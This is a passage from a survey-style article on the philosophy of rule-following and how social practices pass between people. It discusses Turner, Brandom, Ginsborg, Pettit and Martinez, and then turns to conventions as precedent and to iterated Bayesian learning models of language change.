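After the 1994 book, Turner considered whether imitation could supply the missing mechanism. The anthropologist Marcel Mauss had noticed that women in Paris began to walk differently when American films arrived after the First World War. They had apparently picked up the American walk at the cinema, without being taught or corrected. Turner thought mirror neurons might explain this. These nerve cells fire both when an individual makes a movement and when it sees another make it.

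But he denied that they would produce sameness. Millions of people watch Tiger Woods swing a golf club, and none of them has copied his swing exactly. Dancers watching a dance mirror something different from what non-dancers do. So imitation depends on what the imitator's body can already do, and it copies only visible movements. It can spread a walk faster than trial and error would, but it does not transfer whatever makes the original walker walk that way.

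Turner's own explanation combines individual habits with public things that everyone encounters. People who attend the same rituals, play the same games and use the same tools form habits suited to those activities and tools, though the habits differ from person to person. Prayer, for example, affects everyone who prays, but not in the same way. Turner's account reverses the usual explanation, in which people perform a ritual because they already share a way of thinking.

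Objects can produce similar skills in people who have never learned from one another. Turner says that American Indians got horses from Europeans but may have learned little or nothing from them about riding. A horse throws anyone who sits on it badly, so riders on two continents may come to sit in similar ways.

This works less well for the past tense, where nothing in the physical world leads a child to say "walked". Objects are not always enough elsewhere either. Turner cites Michael Polanyi's observation that new equipment and a little training do not create a scientific tradition in a country that lacks one, and adds that laboratories like to hire junior scientists with hands-on experience elsewhere. He takes this to show that people must learn something besides what is written down. It also suggests that they can learn it from one another well enough to take it to a new laboratory,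 which is much of what people ordinarily mean by passing on a practice.

### Accountability and common standards

The philosopher Joseph Rouse replied that the participants in a practice need not have the same thing inside them, because their accountability to one another for what they do holds the practice together. According to Turner, Rouse holds that practices divide actions into correct and incorrect, and that this dividing is itself a practical activity that does not rest on anything more basic.

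In a bus queue, one person waits her turn because she thinks it is fair, and another because he is afraid of a scene. They may not even have the same habit. But if he pushes in, she can object, and he will apologize or make an excuse. On Rouse's view, that is enough for them to take part in the same practice.

Rouse's account answers the claim that people can share a practice only if they have the same thing inside them. It also goes beyond Turner's habits, which explain why people usually stand in line but not why pushing in is wrong. But it is incomplete as an account of reproduction. Newcomers must learn which complaints to make and which excuses to accept, and they learn this from a limited number of incidents at bus stops. If Rouse says only that complaining is part of the practice, he has not explained how newcomers come to complain about the same things as everyone else.

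Turner objects that Rouse's view seems to require a realm of correctness separate from causes, and he doubts that there is one. He also says that the rival accounts of practice hardly conflict except about what needs explaining. This second point seems fairer, because a complete causal explanation of a queue could include everyone's complaints without making them unjustified.

Gulick makes a different criticism in *Prolegomena to a Polanyian Theory of Practice*, calling Turner's account "needlessly atomistic" because it explains practices entirely through individual habits. Turner began his book by setting aside practices defined by a goal, such as a game of chess, a baptism or a jam session. Gulick thinks he should have studied these. Participants in them try to meet a community's standards. When the old practitioners die, new ones continue the practice because they have adopted its goals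 and taken responsibility for its standards.

The bassist and drummer in a jam session, for example, have different habits, and neither could play the other's part. Their playing fits together because each listens to the other and both want the music to work. A list of their separate habits would leave out how they adjust to each other. Turner could add a habit of listening, but the players would have to listen *for* something, such as whether the beat has slipped, and that brings their standards back into the explanation.

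But a newcomer must also learn these goals and standards, by hearing other people play and seeing them wince, so Turner's question about transmission applies to goals and standards too. Gulick partly avoids the question by saying that standards guide people rather than cause them to act. Sellars had already given reason to doubt that contrast, because a trainer who understands a standard can cause a pupil to meet it by correcting the pupil. Gulick is right that standards belong in an explanation of coordinated activities, but we still need to explain how people come to have similar standards.

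### Whether the behaviour is the same

Turner and these critics agree that there is some common behaviour to explain. Roth sympathizes with Turner but doubts even this. Several of Turner's reviewers had accepted that shared practices don't cause anything, but still treated practices as plain facts that anyone could observe. Trevor Pinch, for example, thought the new walk in Paris was obviously there to study. Roth replies that anyone who picks out the walk as one thing to explain has already assumed that the women have something in common.

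Roth draws a comparison with astronomy. Astronomers who believed that the planets circle the earth had to explain why some planets seem to turn back. When they gave up that theory, Roth says, there was no longer any such motion to explain. He thinks the same may happen to "social" facts once people stop believing in the shared rules or visions that grouped the behaviour together. Jacob Burckhardt, for example, explained the art of the Italian Renaissance by a common vision of life. Without that vision, Roth thinks, we may be left with what various individuals did in their own circumstances.

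The worry is reasonable for something as loose as a vision of life, but less so for a walk. A researcher could show strangers unlabelled films of women in Paris, New York and Lyon and ask them to sort the films by gait. If the strangers put Paris with New York and apart from Lyon, they will have found a similarity without assuming a shared rule. The example of the planets supports this reply. Astronomers gave up an explanation of why the planets appear to turn back in the sky, but observers can still record the same positions.

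Roth also argues that although a rule implies that some actions would be mistakes, a mistake does not prove that people share a rule. His small daughter Emma counted every object in front of her and then went on counting the same ones again, and her mistake showed that she lacked a rule of counting. But he watched a man on a television dating show make a hopeless attempt to impress his date, which was a mistake even though no rule determines what impresses people. An observer who hears an elder correct a newcomer therefore cannot conclude from the correction alone that the village has a rule.

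### Bloor's finitism

Roth applies this test to the sociologist David Bloor, who tried to explain meaning without putting rules in people's heads. On Bloor's view, which he called finitism, past uses of a word do not determine how people must use it next. They extend its meaning each time they apply it, and training, not translation, ultimately connects words with the world.

Bloor saw that this needed limits. Any two things are alike in some respect, so if speakers could extend a word to anything that resembled an earlier case, the word would eventually apply to everything and no use of it could be a mistake. He proposed that speakers compare new cases with accepted examples, whose links with the past are "tacitly present" in their way of talking, and that human beings have an innate sense of which things go together.

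Roth thinks each addition defeats Bloor's purpose. If the links are tacit, they must be in speakers' minds, where Bloor did not want to put meaning. If people group things by an innate sense of similarity, society has no necessary role, in his view.

The second half of this criticism is hasty. An innate sense of similarity might still leave a newcomer with four ways to sort pots. Society would then be essential, because the elders' examples and corrections would teach children to sort by handle in one village and by glaze in the next. Bloor can therefore say that biology narrows the options and training selects among them.

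Bloor's account of mistakes is still unsatisfactory. Suppose the elders look at pot 23 in bad light and apply the word to it, although it has no handle. If meaning extends only as far as actual use, it is unclear whether they have made a mistake or extended the word. Bloor could say it was a mistake if they take it back in the morning. But they would then say they were wrong the night before, not merely that they have changed their policy. Kripke's appeal to the community has similar trouble with errors that everyone makes.

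### Turner's later views

Thirty years after his book, Turner said he was probably not very different from Bloor in some ways, and that his criticisms had concerned shortcuts in explanation. In *An Interview with Stephen Turner* (2025), by Shove, Baeriswyl and Turner, he keeps his original argument but gives more weight to public objects. Standard screw threads, for instance, let plumbers who have never met do work that fits together. Such objects contain knowledge that their users no longer need.

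Turner also agrees with Roth up to a point. He now says that people discover a practice by comparison, usually when an expectation fails. He once had a Chinese head of department who would fall silent in conversation. Turner assumed that he had been unclear and repeated himself more forcefully, which produced more silence. A travel guide eventually told him that this was how Chinese people reacted when they disliked what they were hearing. He would not have noticed the practice if he had grown up with it. But unlike Roth, he insists that there is a real phenomenon to explain. A silence that one person can misread and another can explain does seem to be more than a product of theory.

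Turner says in the interview that people do not have "cookie cutter brains that have downloaded the same programme". Artificial networks can be alike in this way. Anyone with the 211,600 connection strengths and the thresholds from Rumelhart and McClelland's network could have copied them into a second computer. The two networks would then have been the same inside, by a well-understood process. So Turner's argument depends on how human beings learn, and does not show that inner sameness is impossible in principle. The copy would also have been just as likely as the original to give "typted" as the past tense of "type". Even though the two networks matched perfectly, that answer would have been wrong, because English speakers say "typed".

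## What a speaker has that a trained parrot lacks (1994 onwards)

"Typted" is easy to identify as a mistake because English speakers say "typed". It is harder to tell what a learner has learned when all its answers are right. Suppose a parrot, a five-year-old girl and an accountant each hear "2, 4, 6, 8" and continue with "10, 12, 14". The parrot's owner has rewarded it with seeds for making these sounds. The girl learned the chant from her older brother, and nobody has taught her to add. The accountant knows that each number is two more than the one before.

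Sellars's idea of pattern-governed behaviour does not distinguish the parrot from the girl. Both say "10" because other people encouraged the pattern, and neither intends to keep to it. Later philosophers have tried to say what else a speaker needs.

### Reasons and commitments

The American philosopher Robert Brandom developed Sellars's account of meaning in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He grants that an owner could train a parrot to say "That's red" exactly when a human observer would. A thermostat responds just as reliably to cold. But Brandom holds that neither the parrot nor the thermostat understands its responses, even though those responses can mean something to us.

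Brandom holds that a trained parrot's utterances lack a role in reasoning, and he identifies the content of what people say with that role. Like Sellars, he thinks a speaker who understands a word must know both when it is right to use it and what follows from using it. A parrot that says "red" at the right times has mastered at most the first of these.

Whole sentences come first in this theory because, as Brandom (2018) explains, what a sentence states can both serve as a reason and need one. So we should take the accountant's "10" as short for "10 comes next". Unlike the parrot, she can answer someone who asks why by saying that 8 and 2 make 10, and she can conclude that 11 will never come up, however long she continues.

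When the accountant says that 10 comes next, she also commits herself to that claim. If she later writes 11 in the series, a colleague can point out the conflict, and she will have to withdraw one of the two answers or explain herself. Brandom compares conversation to keeping score, because speakers keep track of what others have committed themselves to and what they are entitled to claim. Nobody keeps score for the parrot, so if it says "11" tomorrow, its owner may withhold the seed but will not accuse it of contradicting itself.

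Brandom objects to a simpler theory, which leaves other people out and defines a mistake as a departure from the regularity a learner has shown so far. He points out that any finite stretch of behaviour shows many regularities. Suppose the parrot says "2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14" and then "2". It has departed from adding 2 each time, but it has kept to counting by twos up to 14 and starting again. Whatever the parrot says next will continue some regularity and break another, so we cannot use this definition to identify mistakes until someone says which regularity counts.

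This is another case of underdetermination, but here it is a problem for a definition rather than for a learner. The argument seems decisive against the simple theory but not against Sellars's, because Sellars can appeal to what the trainers had in mind.

Brandom also rejects "regulism", his name for the view that the standard must be a stated principle. Huemer (2020), in *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, suspects that this view comes from thinking too much about chess and the law, where people have written the rules down. People can learn many games just by watching. If the standard is neither a bare regularity nor a stated principle, it must exist in what people do before anyone puts it into words. Brandom finds it in the way people treat one another's performances as correct or incorrect.

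If treating something as incorrect consists in punishing it, the same objection returns, because a finite record of punishments also fits many regularities, and people can punish someone by mistake. Brandom accepts this. He explains meaning by norms, but he does not try to explain norms by anything that is not already normative. He therefore does not assume what he promised to explain, but he also does not explain how a creature that has never taken part in giving reasons could begin to do so, which an account of reproduction needs to do.

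On this account, a newcomer must learn which claims support which others and how to answer for what she says. The girl with the chant has done this for some topics, since she can argue about whose turn it is, but she has no reasons to give for "10". By Brandom's test, she is therefore in the same position as the parrot with respect to the number series.

Under this test, a right answer is only output matching if the learner cannot use it in reasoning. But the owner could keep training the parrot, teaching it to reply "8 and 2 make 10" when someone asks "Why?", and then to say "No" to "Is 11 in the series?". Each trick adds to the outputs the parrot matches, and the test doesn't specify how many tricks would be enough. A more promising test would use consequences the owner never rehearsed, such as how many shoes five people need.

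Real parrots may also be able to do more than the imaginary one. Nelson (2020), in *What Frege asked Alex the parrot*, points out that philosophers often play down the abilities of talking animals as mimicry, and sets Brandom's comparison against Alex, a grey parrot who had learned some number words. Alex could say how many objects of one kind and colour were on a mixed tray. This required picking out the right objects by two features, which is a good deal more than making a fixed sound at a fixed sight. Whether he could also use "four" as a reason for something has to be settled by experiments, not by the fact that he was a parrot.

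### The sense that a step fits

Hannah Ginsborg's *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011) focuses on the girl's case. In its version, a child who has learned to count by twos by listening to other people and responding to their encouragement goes on from 40 to 42. The same points apply to going on from 8 to 10. If someone asks the girl whether she should have said "9" instead, she will be puzzled. She will insist that 10 comes next, or that it belongs after 8, with as much conviction as the accountant. But she cannot justify her answer by citing a rule, and she may not understand the question "What is 8 plus 2?".

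Ginsborg similarly describes a child who sorts coloured things without yet having the concept green. The child puts a green spoon in the box with the other green things and takes it, unlike the blue spoon, to belong there. In both cases the child takes her response to be appropriate to what came before, and she need not first recognize a rule that it obeys. Ginsborg calls this primitive normativity.

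Ginsborg wants a middle position between two explanations that both seem wrong. If the girl has only a disposition to say "10", she is like a clever parrot, and it is hard to see how she could come to understand. If she says "10" because she recognizes that she has been adding two, she already has the understanding that her lessons should give her. Ginsborg allows that the girl's response may have the same kind of causes as the parrot's. But the girl also has an attitude to her own response, which she can have before she grasps any rule, and her grasp of the rule "add two" can then develop out of that attitude.

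Ginsborg uses the same idea to answer Kripke. Kripke's sceptic assumes that a speaker ought to say "125" only if she meant addition in the past, and then challenges her to prove that she did. Ginsborg denies the assumption, arguing that the speaker ought to say "125" now given her earlier answers, whatever she meant by them. On this account, to mean addition is to be disposed to give the sum while taking each answer to be appropriate given the earlier ones. Taking the answers to be appropriate adds some of the "ought" that Kripke found missing from the disposition alone.

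But people can have the same sense of fit about a wrong answer. Wittgenstein's pupil, who writes 1004 after 1000, is just as sure that he is going on properly. Ginsborg says that the pupil is going wrong in the primitive sense. But he has the same kind of attitude to 1004 as other pupils have to 1002, so the attitude cannot be what makes 1002 right. There must be a further fact that 1002 is the appropriate number, and the sceptic will ask what that fact consists in. *Concepts, Normativity, and Self-Knowledge*, a paper on Ginsborg's proposal, also concludes that the proposal offers no escape from Kripke's dilemma.

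In *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?* (2021), Tim Thornton raises a different problem. He finds that Ginsborg describes the child in two ways. In one passage, the child has no conception of what saying "42" after "40" has in common with saying "40" after "38". Thornton calls this the "no conception" reading. In another passage, the child insists that 42 fits what she had been doing, which suggests that she has some idea of what that was. On this "local conception" reading, she could show someone what she is doing by giving examples but could not state it in general terms.

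Thornton thinks Ginsborg needs the first reading. Her reply to Kripke works only if what the girl ought to say does not depend on any earlier conception, however modest. If the girl had a local conception of what she was doing when she said "2, 4, 6, 8", the sceptic could ask what made it a conception of counting by twos and not of following another rule that gives the same numbers up to 8.

But he thinks the first reading gives up too much. If the girl has no idea what she is trying to do, it is hard to see how she could fail at it. She would say the numbers that a rule requires without following the rule, as the parrot does. Many ways of continuing agree with her steps so far, and nothing in her own view would narrow them down. If 10 is still the right number, it is right because of an outside standard that has nothing to do with her.

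The sports cheer "2, 4, 6, 8, who do we appreciate?" gives Thornton's objection some support. A girl who shouts "10" after "8" has got the cheer wrong, so what fits after 8 depends on whether she is counting or cheering. She doesn't need a theory of either, but if she had no idea which she was doing, it would be odd to say that 10 seemed to her to *fit*. Ginsborg can reply that counting and cheering are part of the circumstances to which the girl responds. But that is also true of the parrot if its owner has trained it to say different things at home and at the stadium.

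Thornton prefers the second reading. The girl's conception may be local, in that she can express it only by showing how the chant goes, and it may not reach beyond 100. Similarly, the child with the spoons may be undecided about very dark greens or green glass. Each child can later extend her conception to more cases and put it into words.

This also gives Thornton a partial answer to Fodor, who argued that nobody can learn a concept by testing hypotheses about it unless they already have the concept. When the girl hears her brother talk about "counting in twos", she can ask herself whether he means what she has been doing. To test that hypothesis, she needs her local conception but not her brother's full concept. Thornton admits that a local conception is already a conception, so this answer helps to explain how the girl gets from simple concepts to better ones, but not how she got the simple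 ones from mere dispositions.

So Ginsborg assumes less than Thornton, but she has difficulty saying what makes a step right. Thornton avoids that difficulty by assuming more at the outset. On both accounts, lessons have to give the learner a way of going on and something more. Rewarding a parrot with seeds can give it the way of going on. Neither philosopher says what in a child's lessons produces the sense of fit, and children may simply bring it with them.

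For Ginsborg, a learner that gives the right numbers without this sense is only matching outputs. We could never tell from the numbers alone that the sense was missing. Surprise or protest at "9" would be better evidence, and it isn't obvious that only humans could react this way. *Animal Normativity (2019)* uses Ginsborg's notion as one of two models for what a sense of norms in other animals might be.

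### Disagreement as a sign of error

In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, Philip Pettit imagines "humanoids", creatures who are like us except that they do not yet follow rules, and asks what practices would lead them to start following them. His model is David Lewis's explanation of convention, which begins with people who have no conventions and shows how they would probably come to have them. Pettit is not trying to reconstruct prehistory.

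Pettit concentrates on basic rules, which people follow without being able to define what they are looking for. Most of us can tell games from other activities, for example, but could not say what makes something a game. To follow such a rule, on his account, a person must consciously try to get it right, and it must be evident that they may fail. The accountant can meet this demand even though she says "10" without a thought, provided that an odd number would make her stop and check. Pettit compares this kind of control to that of a cowboy who strolls behind a herd, singing, and acts only when an animal strays.

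The humanoids begin with what Pettit calls sensitization. After a few rewards, a pigeon will peck at triangular doors of any size or colour. It responds to triangles as a class, and Pettit is willing to say that it believes of each one that it is triangular. The parrot is in the same position if it continues the series no matter whose voice starts it. But the pigeon can attend only to particular doors. It cannot think about triangularity, so it cannot try to find triangles and wonder whether it has succeeded.

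Pettit next argues that the need to act together would make classes, as well as their members, objects of attention. People who gather plants together, for example, must be able to think about the kind of plant they want and expect their partners to have the same kind in mind. The humanoids would probably start to use signs for these classes, such as "tigroo" for a kind of animal. Pettit relies here on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who reports that children between one and three roll balls back and forth and build towers with a partner, and expect the partner to keep to the activity.

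Suppose the girl and her brother jump up a staircase two steps at a time and call out the number of each step they land on. They both know what game they are playing. After "8" they jump again, and she calls "10" while he calls "12". They may be puzzled and stop playing, but each has been calling whatever number they were disposed to call, and so far nothing has given them the idea that such a number could be wrong. Pettit says in *Pettit's Wittgenstein* that each is playing a game they "cannot lose".

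Teaching and learning change this. If the children learned to count stairs from the same people, and each thinks the other can do it, they will assume that they are trying to keep track of the same thing. Then they cannot both be right, and one of them must have missed something, perhaps by looking away during a jump. They can go back and count, or ask a third child, and if most people say "10" the brother will probably give way. Pettit stresses that the brother does so because he takes the others' agreement as evidence about which step he is on, not just to keep the peace.

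The humanoids gradually learn what causes mistakes, such as poor light or distance, and can then spot a likely error without taking a vote. They can also set some disputes aside, for instance by deciding that a word is vague. Even the majority can be wrong. Pettit mentions a recent suggestion that earlier generations were less sensitive to violet and missed it, which would explain why painters began to use it only in the 1860s. Whether or not this is true, his account allows for everyone having overlooked something, which Kripke's appeal to the community does not easily do.

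Alexander Miller has suggested that Pettit's story may be circular, because it presupposes the rule-following it claims to explain. The charge is plausible at the last stage, where the children assume that there is one right number. Pettit replies that they need not have thought of this, as long as they act as if it were so by stopping and counting again when they disagree. This is a good answer, because a disposition to recheck when someone disagrees is no more mysterious than a disposition to say "10", and it gives "I was wrong" a use before anyone has a concept of error.

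The middle stage is less well supported. Pettit shows that it would be useful for the humanoids to attend to kinds of plants and games, but not how a creature that attends only to particular things could start attending to kinds. He thinks children who protest when a partner stops rolling the ball have the *kind* of game in mind, and he may be right. But a dog will also drop a ball at someone's feet and bark until the person throws it. If the dog is responding only to that particular ball and person, a toddler might be too.

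A further question is which pattern the humanoids are tracking. Pettit holds that something is red if and only if it is disposed to look red to competent observers when nothing hinders them. For sums too long to finish in a lifetime, he would have to count the shortness of life as a hindrance and say what people would answer without it. Kripke denied that anyone knows what they would answer. So the genealogy does much better at explaining how a community can come to treat its answers as right or wrong than at explaining why there are right answers to sums the community could never finish.

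On this account, learners have to become sensitive to the same class of things in a similar way, and then be ready to treat other people as a check on that sensitivity. The similarity comes partly from a shared bias, since teachers can draw out only responses that their pupils are able to acquire. Pettit would say that the parrot is matching outputs, and so is a schoolboy who says "10" only because the other pupils are saying it. The boy wants to agree with them and does not care whether they have counted properly.

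### Correcting newcomers

Pettit starts from two parties who regard each other as competent. The relation with a newcomer is usually less equal, because an elder corrects a child and not the reverse. Camilo Martinez (2024), in *Taught rules*, argues that such correction turns a regularity into a norm. His example is fair sharing, and he offers the argument only as a proof of concept.

He begins with a gap in evolutionary explanations of fairness. These show why people who must divide something tend to share it equally, but not why they think it *wrong* to take more. In the standard model, two players each demand a share of a cake, and if the demands come to more than the whole, both get nothing. With three possible demands, a player receives the following percentage of the cake:

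| Player's demand | Partner demands 40% | Partner demands 50% | Partner demands 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (modest) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 50% (fair) | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 60% (greedy) | 60 | 0 | 0 |

In Martinez's simulation, 1,000 players play 200 rounds and tend to copy those who do better. With hardly any newcomers, nearly everyone soon demands half. He then replaces a tenth of the players after every round with newcomers who make random demands. The share of players demanding half keeps rising and falling, and never reaches 90 per cent.

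Martinez argues that copying is a poor way to make newcomers conform. A fair player who meets a greedy one gets nothing, sees a modest player with 40 per cent, and may copy the wrong person. Teaching would work faster. This is a sound point, but the payoffs in the table limit it. If *g* is the proportion of greedy players, fair players get 50(1 − *g*) on average, which is less than the modest players' 40 only when *g* is more than a fifth. Below that proportion, some unlucky players will turn modest, but copying will still lead the population back towards fairness.

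To teach by correction, elders must notice when a newcomer departs from the practice and respond. Martinez argues that this requires more than predicting what newcomers will do. A birdwatcher who expects a robin to sing and hears nothing changes his mind about the robin. When the girl's mother hears "2, 4, 6, 8, 9", she may also have expected 10, but she treats the 9 as a failure and tells the girl to try again. Martinez says that once elders generally respond this way, they are treating the practice as a rule.

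Martinez criticizes earlier explanations for assuming this attitude. The economist Robert Sugden, for example, held that people resent those who disappoint reasonable expectations. Martinez answers that if a friend who has always given him a fancy birthday present doesn't give him one this year, he may be disappointed, but he has no reason to resent the friend unless the friend promised one. People resent a greedy player only if they already think the player ought to have shared.

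A similar objection applies to his own proposal. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with its setting and turns on the heating, but it does not regard the cold as wrong. If correcting newcomers means only changing what they do, elders could do it without regarding anything as wrong either. If it means treating what newcomers did as wrong, correction already includes that attitude and so does not explain it.

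Martinez partly answers this by arguing that elders who thought of the practice as merely advantageous would be weak teachers, since a newcomer could always reply that her interests had changed. So it helps if elders think that departures are wrong. Teaching takes effort from the teacher and benefits everyone, but groups that teach may do better than groups that don't, so natural selection may have favoured people who can think in terms of right and wrong. This could explain why such an attitude spread once some people had it, but not what it adds to the elders' readiness to correct.

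The parrot raises a further difficulty. Its owner monitors and corrects it too, and may even say "Wrong!" when it squawks "9". So being corrected cannot be what separates the girl from the parrot. Martinez's argument locates the norm in the elders, and a newcomer who had learned only to avoid their corrections would be matching outputs. To have the norm herself, the girl must come to correct in her turn, as Sellars's learners eventually do. When her brother says "2, 4, 6, 9", she tells him that he has left out the 8. (Psychologists have since tested how early children object in this way.)

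At least for language, elders must also accept correction from the young. Huemer holds that following a rule involves an inclination to calibrate one's behaviour to that of other members of the community. Languages keep changing, so an elder who only corrected the young would gradually lose touch with how people speak. Elders must be able to treat some departures from their usage as mistakes and learn from other departures.

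An owner with enough seeds could train the parrot to squawk whenever someone says "9" after "8", and it would match this output too. But suppose the brother explains that he is not counting by twos but reading out the numbers of the houses where he delivers newspapers. The girl can see that her objection no longer applies and take it back, although nobody has rewarded her for doing so. The parrot will go on squawking until its owner trains it to stop.

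## What survives when each generation learns from the last (1998 onwards)

The girl learned to count by twos from her brother, who had learned it from someone else. Much of what people know has passed through many learners, each of whom had only the examples the previous one happened to give. Small changes can build up from one learner to the next, so knowing how one pupil learns from one teacher isn't enough to predict whether a pattern will survive ten such steps, or what will replace it.

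### Precedent

In 1998 the philosopher Ruth Millikan defined a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) adopt this definition and try to make it exact.

People reproduce a pattern, in this sense, if a different source would have led them to a different version. An English speaker who says "hello" on picking up the phone would say something else if everyone around her did. The copy need not be perfect, and nobody has to imitate anyone. A driver who keeps to the right to avoid a crash reproduces a pattern by fitting in with the other drivers. The second half of the definition separates conventions from skills. Apprentices copy a carpenter's way of cutting a joint mainly because the joint holds, whereas people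 use red and green at Christmas mainly because other people do.

Leibo and colleagues model a person as a memory of past situations and what people did in them, together with a network that continues patterns much as a language model continues a text. They test for precedent by imagining an edit to that memory. Suppose a receptionist answers the phone with "hello", and we replace "hello" with "duck duck duck" in a fraction *f* of her memories of phone calls, whoever was speaking. If she is sensitive to convention, editing all of these memories makes her less likely to say "hello" than before, and more likely to say "duck duck duck" than "hello". The new greeting must also become more likely as *f* grows. The weight of precedent is the smallest *f* that makes the probability of the new greeting exceed a chosen level. For example, if at least 60 per cent of the memories must be edited before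 she says "duck duck duck" more than 80 per cent of the time, the weight for that level is 0.6.

Patterns that need many people are more fragile, because the probabilities multiply. If ten people each do their part 99 per cent of the time, the pattern succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but if each does it 90 per cent of the time, the pattern succeeds only 35 per cent.

Precedent alone does not determine what a newcomer will do next. If all the receptionist's precedents come from telephone calls, she has to treat her first video call as either similar to them or different. Leibo and colleagues define similarity by what a person's own network would do, so two people with the same memories but different networks could extend the same precedents differently. For simplicity, they assume everyone has the same network. They also conjecture that newcomers will adopt a population's norms, but only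 if their networks are close enough to everyone else's. A pattern could therefore last because of precedent or because of what learners bring with them, and models of long chains of learners help to separate the two.

### A chain of Bayesian learners

In iterated learning, each learner's output becomes the next learner's training data, whereas learning in the limit involves only one learner. The linguist Simon Kirby introduced a model of iterated learning in 2001 to study how languages change. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where a chain of learners ends up if they all reason by Bayes' rule.

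A Bayesian learner has a list of hypotheses, here rules for using a word, and a prior, which is the probability the learner gives each rule before hearing anything. After hearing data *d*, the learner gives rule *h* the posterior probability

P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*) / P(*d*).

Here P(*d* | *h*) is the chance that a speaker with rule *h* produces *d*, and P(*d*) is the average of that chance over all the rules, weighted by their priors. The learner then samples a rule, adopting each one with a probability equal to its posterior. Griffiths and Kalish point out that people in many experiments choose options roughly in proportion to their probabilities.

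Suppose a language has two possible rules. Speakers with rule A say "a" 90 per cent of the time and "b" otherwise, while speakers with rule B say "a" only 10 per cent of the time. Every learner starts with a prior probability of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and hears one item from the previous learner. The posterior probability of A is 0.72/0.74, or 0.973, if the learner hears "a", and 0.08/0.26, or 0.308, if the learner hears "b".

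If the chain instead begins in a community that uses B, the first learner has a 0.9 chance of hearing "b", so the chance of adopting A is 0.9 × 0.308 + 0.1 × 0.973, or 0.37. The second learner adopts A with a chance of 0.91 if the first did and 0.37 otherwise, which gives 0.57 overall. The chance of using A eventually settles at 0.8, with each generation closing a little under half of the remaining gap.

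The resting point is the learners' own prior, and Griffiths and Kalish prove that this holds for any list of rules. The argument is short:

1. Suppose the chance that a teacher uses each rule already equals that rule's prior, P(*h*).
2. The chance that the next learner hears *d* is then P(*d*), the same average that appears in Bayes' rule. For "a" in the example, it is 0.74.
3. The chance that the learner hears *d* and adopts *h* is P(*d*) × P(*h* | *d*). By Bayes' rule, this equals P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*), because P(*d*) cancels.
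4. Adding this up over everything the learner might hear gives P(*h*), since the chances of all the things a speaker with rule *h* might say add up to 1.
5. So the learner uses each rule with a chance equal to its prior, just as the teacher did.

By a standard theorem, chains of this kind approach the resting point from any start, provided that every rule can eventually give way to every other and the chain doesn't go round in a fixed cycle. The first condition would fail if speakers never made errors and the two rules had no outputs in common. Learners would then always recognize their teacher's rule, and a community that began with B would keep it for ever.

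### How much each learner hears

How much each learner hears affects how long the chain takes to reach the long-run figure, but not the figure itself. The table gives the chance that a learner uses A when the chain begins with B.

| Items each learner hears | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
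| 5 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

With ten items per learner, the chain takes about 290 generations to get halfway to its resting point, or more than 7,000 years at 25 years per generation. Children hear common words thousands of times, so for these words the chain may never reach the long-run state the theorem describes.

It comes sooner for rules that differ only in rare cases. Two grammars might agree about everything except one kind of question that a child hears a few times before growing up. However much the child hears in total, only those few questions help to decide between the grammars, so the choice depends mostly on the child's prior. This supports Chomsky's suspicion that children's own tendencies explain why they agree about sentences they have hardly ever heard.

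The example also yields a measure of precedent in Millikan's sense, which is how much a learner's chance of using A depends on whether the chain began with A or B. If each learner hears one item, that chance differs between the two chains by 0.53 for the first learners, 0.28 for the second and 0.002 for the tenth. So a tenth learner who uses A in a chain that began with A would have been almost exactly as likely to use it if the chain had begun with B, and the rule's presence after ten generations owes almost nothing to precedent. With ten items per learner, the tenth learners in the two chains still differ by 0.98, so there the old rule has survived by precedent. Someone who saw only that later learners use the same rule as earlier ones could not tell these cases apart.

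### Learners who pick the likeliest rule

A learner could instead always adopt the rule with the highest posterior. With a prior of 0.8 for A, such a learner adopts A after "a" and B after "b". Each rule produces the other's typical item 10 per cent of the time, so changes are equally likely in both directions, and the long-run chance of A is 0.5. If the prior for A is 0.95, A still has a posterior of 0.68 after "b", so the learner always adopts A and the long-run chance of A is 1. The learner's behaviour changes at a prior of 0.9, so every prior for A between 0.5 and 0.9 gives the same long-run chance of 0.5.

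If these learners hear two items, a mixed pair such as "a, b" favours neither rule, so they choose A, which has the higher prior. A speaker with B produces at least one "a" in 19 out of 100 pairs, and each of these pairs leads the next learner to A. A speaker with A produces "b, b", which leads the next learner to B, in only 1 out of 100 pairs. The long-run chance of A is therefore 0.19/(0.19 + 0.01), or 0.95. This holds even if the prior for A is only 0.51, whereas a chain of samplers with that prior would end at 0.51.

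This matters for explaining features that all or nearly all languages share. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* considers the objection that cultural evolution only reveals what biology has already built into each learner. This is true of where the chain ends if the learners are samplers. But learners who pick the most likely rule can turn a slight preference into a nearly universal feature, and *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* warns that the strength of a constraint on learners may be unrelated to how widely languages reflect it.

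Griffiths and Kalish compared the two kinds of learner in a larger simulation. Its languages had four possible two-syllable words for four meanings, which can be pictured as a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. In the four compositional languages, one syllable gives the colour and the other the shape. In the 256 holistic languages, any word can go with any meaning. When the compositional languages had a combined prior of 0.5, samplers spoke one of them about half the time, however many examples they heard. Learners who picked the most likely language never left the compositional languages when they heard only one example each. With ten examples each, they sometimes adopted a holistic language but soon returned to a compositional one.

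Kirby and others had argued that structured languages emerge because each generation hears few examples, and structured languages are easier to learn from so few. The simulation suggests that this explanation depends on how learners choose a language. The evidence about human learners is mixed. People often match probabilities in the laboratory, but Griffiths and Kalish say hardly anyone had examined the question for language.

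### Nine generations in the laboratory

In 2007 Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky tested whether chains of people also drift towards their biases. They needed a task for which psychologists already knew people's bias, so they chose one in which people learn how one quantity depends on another. In earlier experiments with such tasks, people's first guesses tended to follow a rising straight line, and people needed the least training to learn that relationship.

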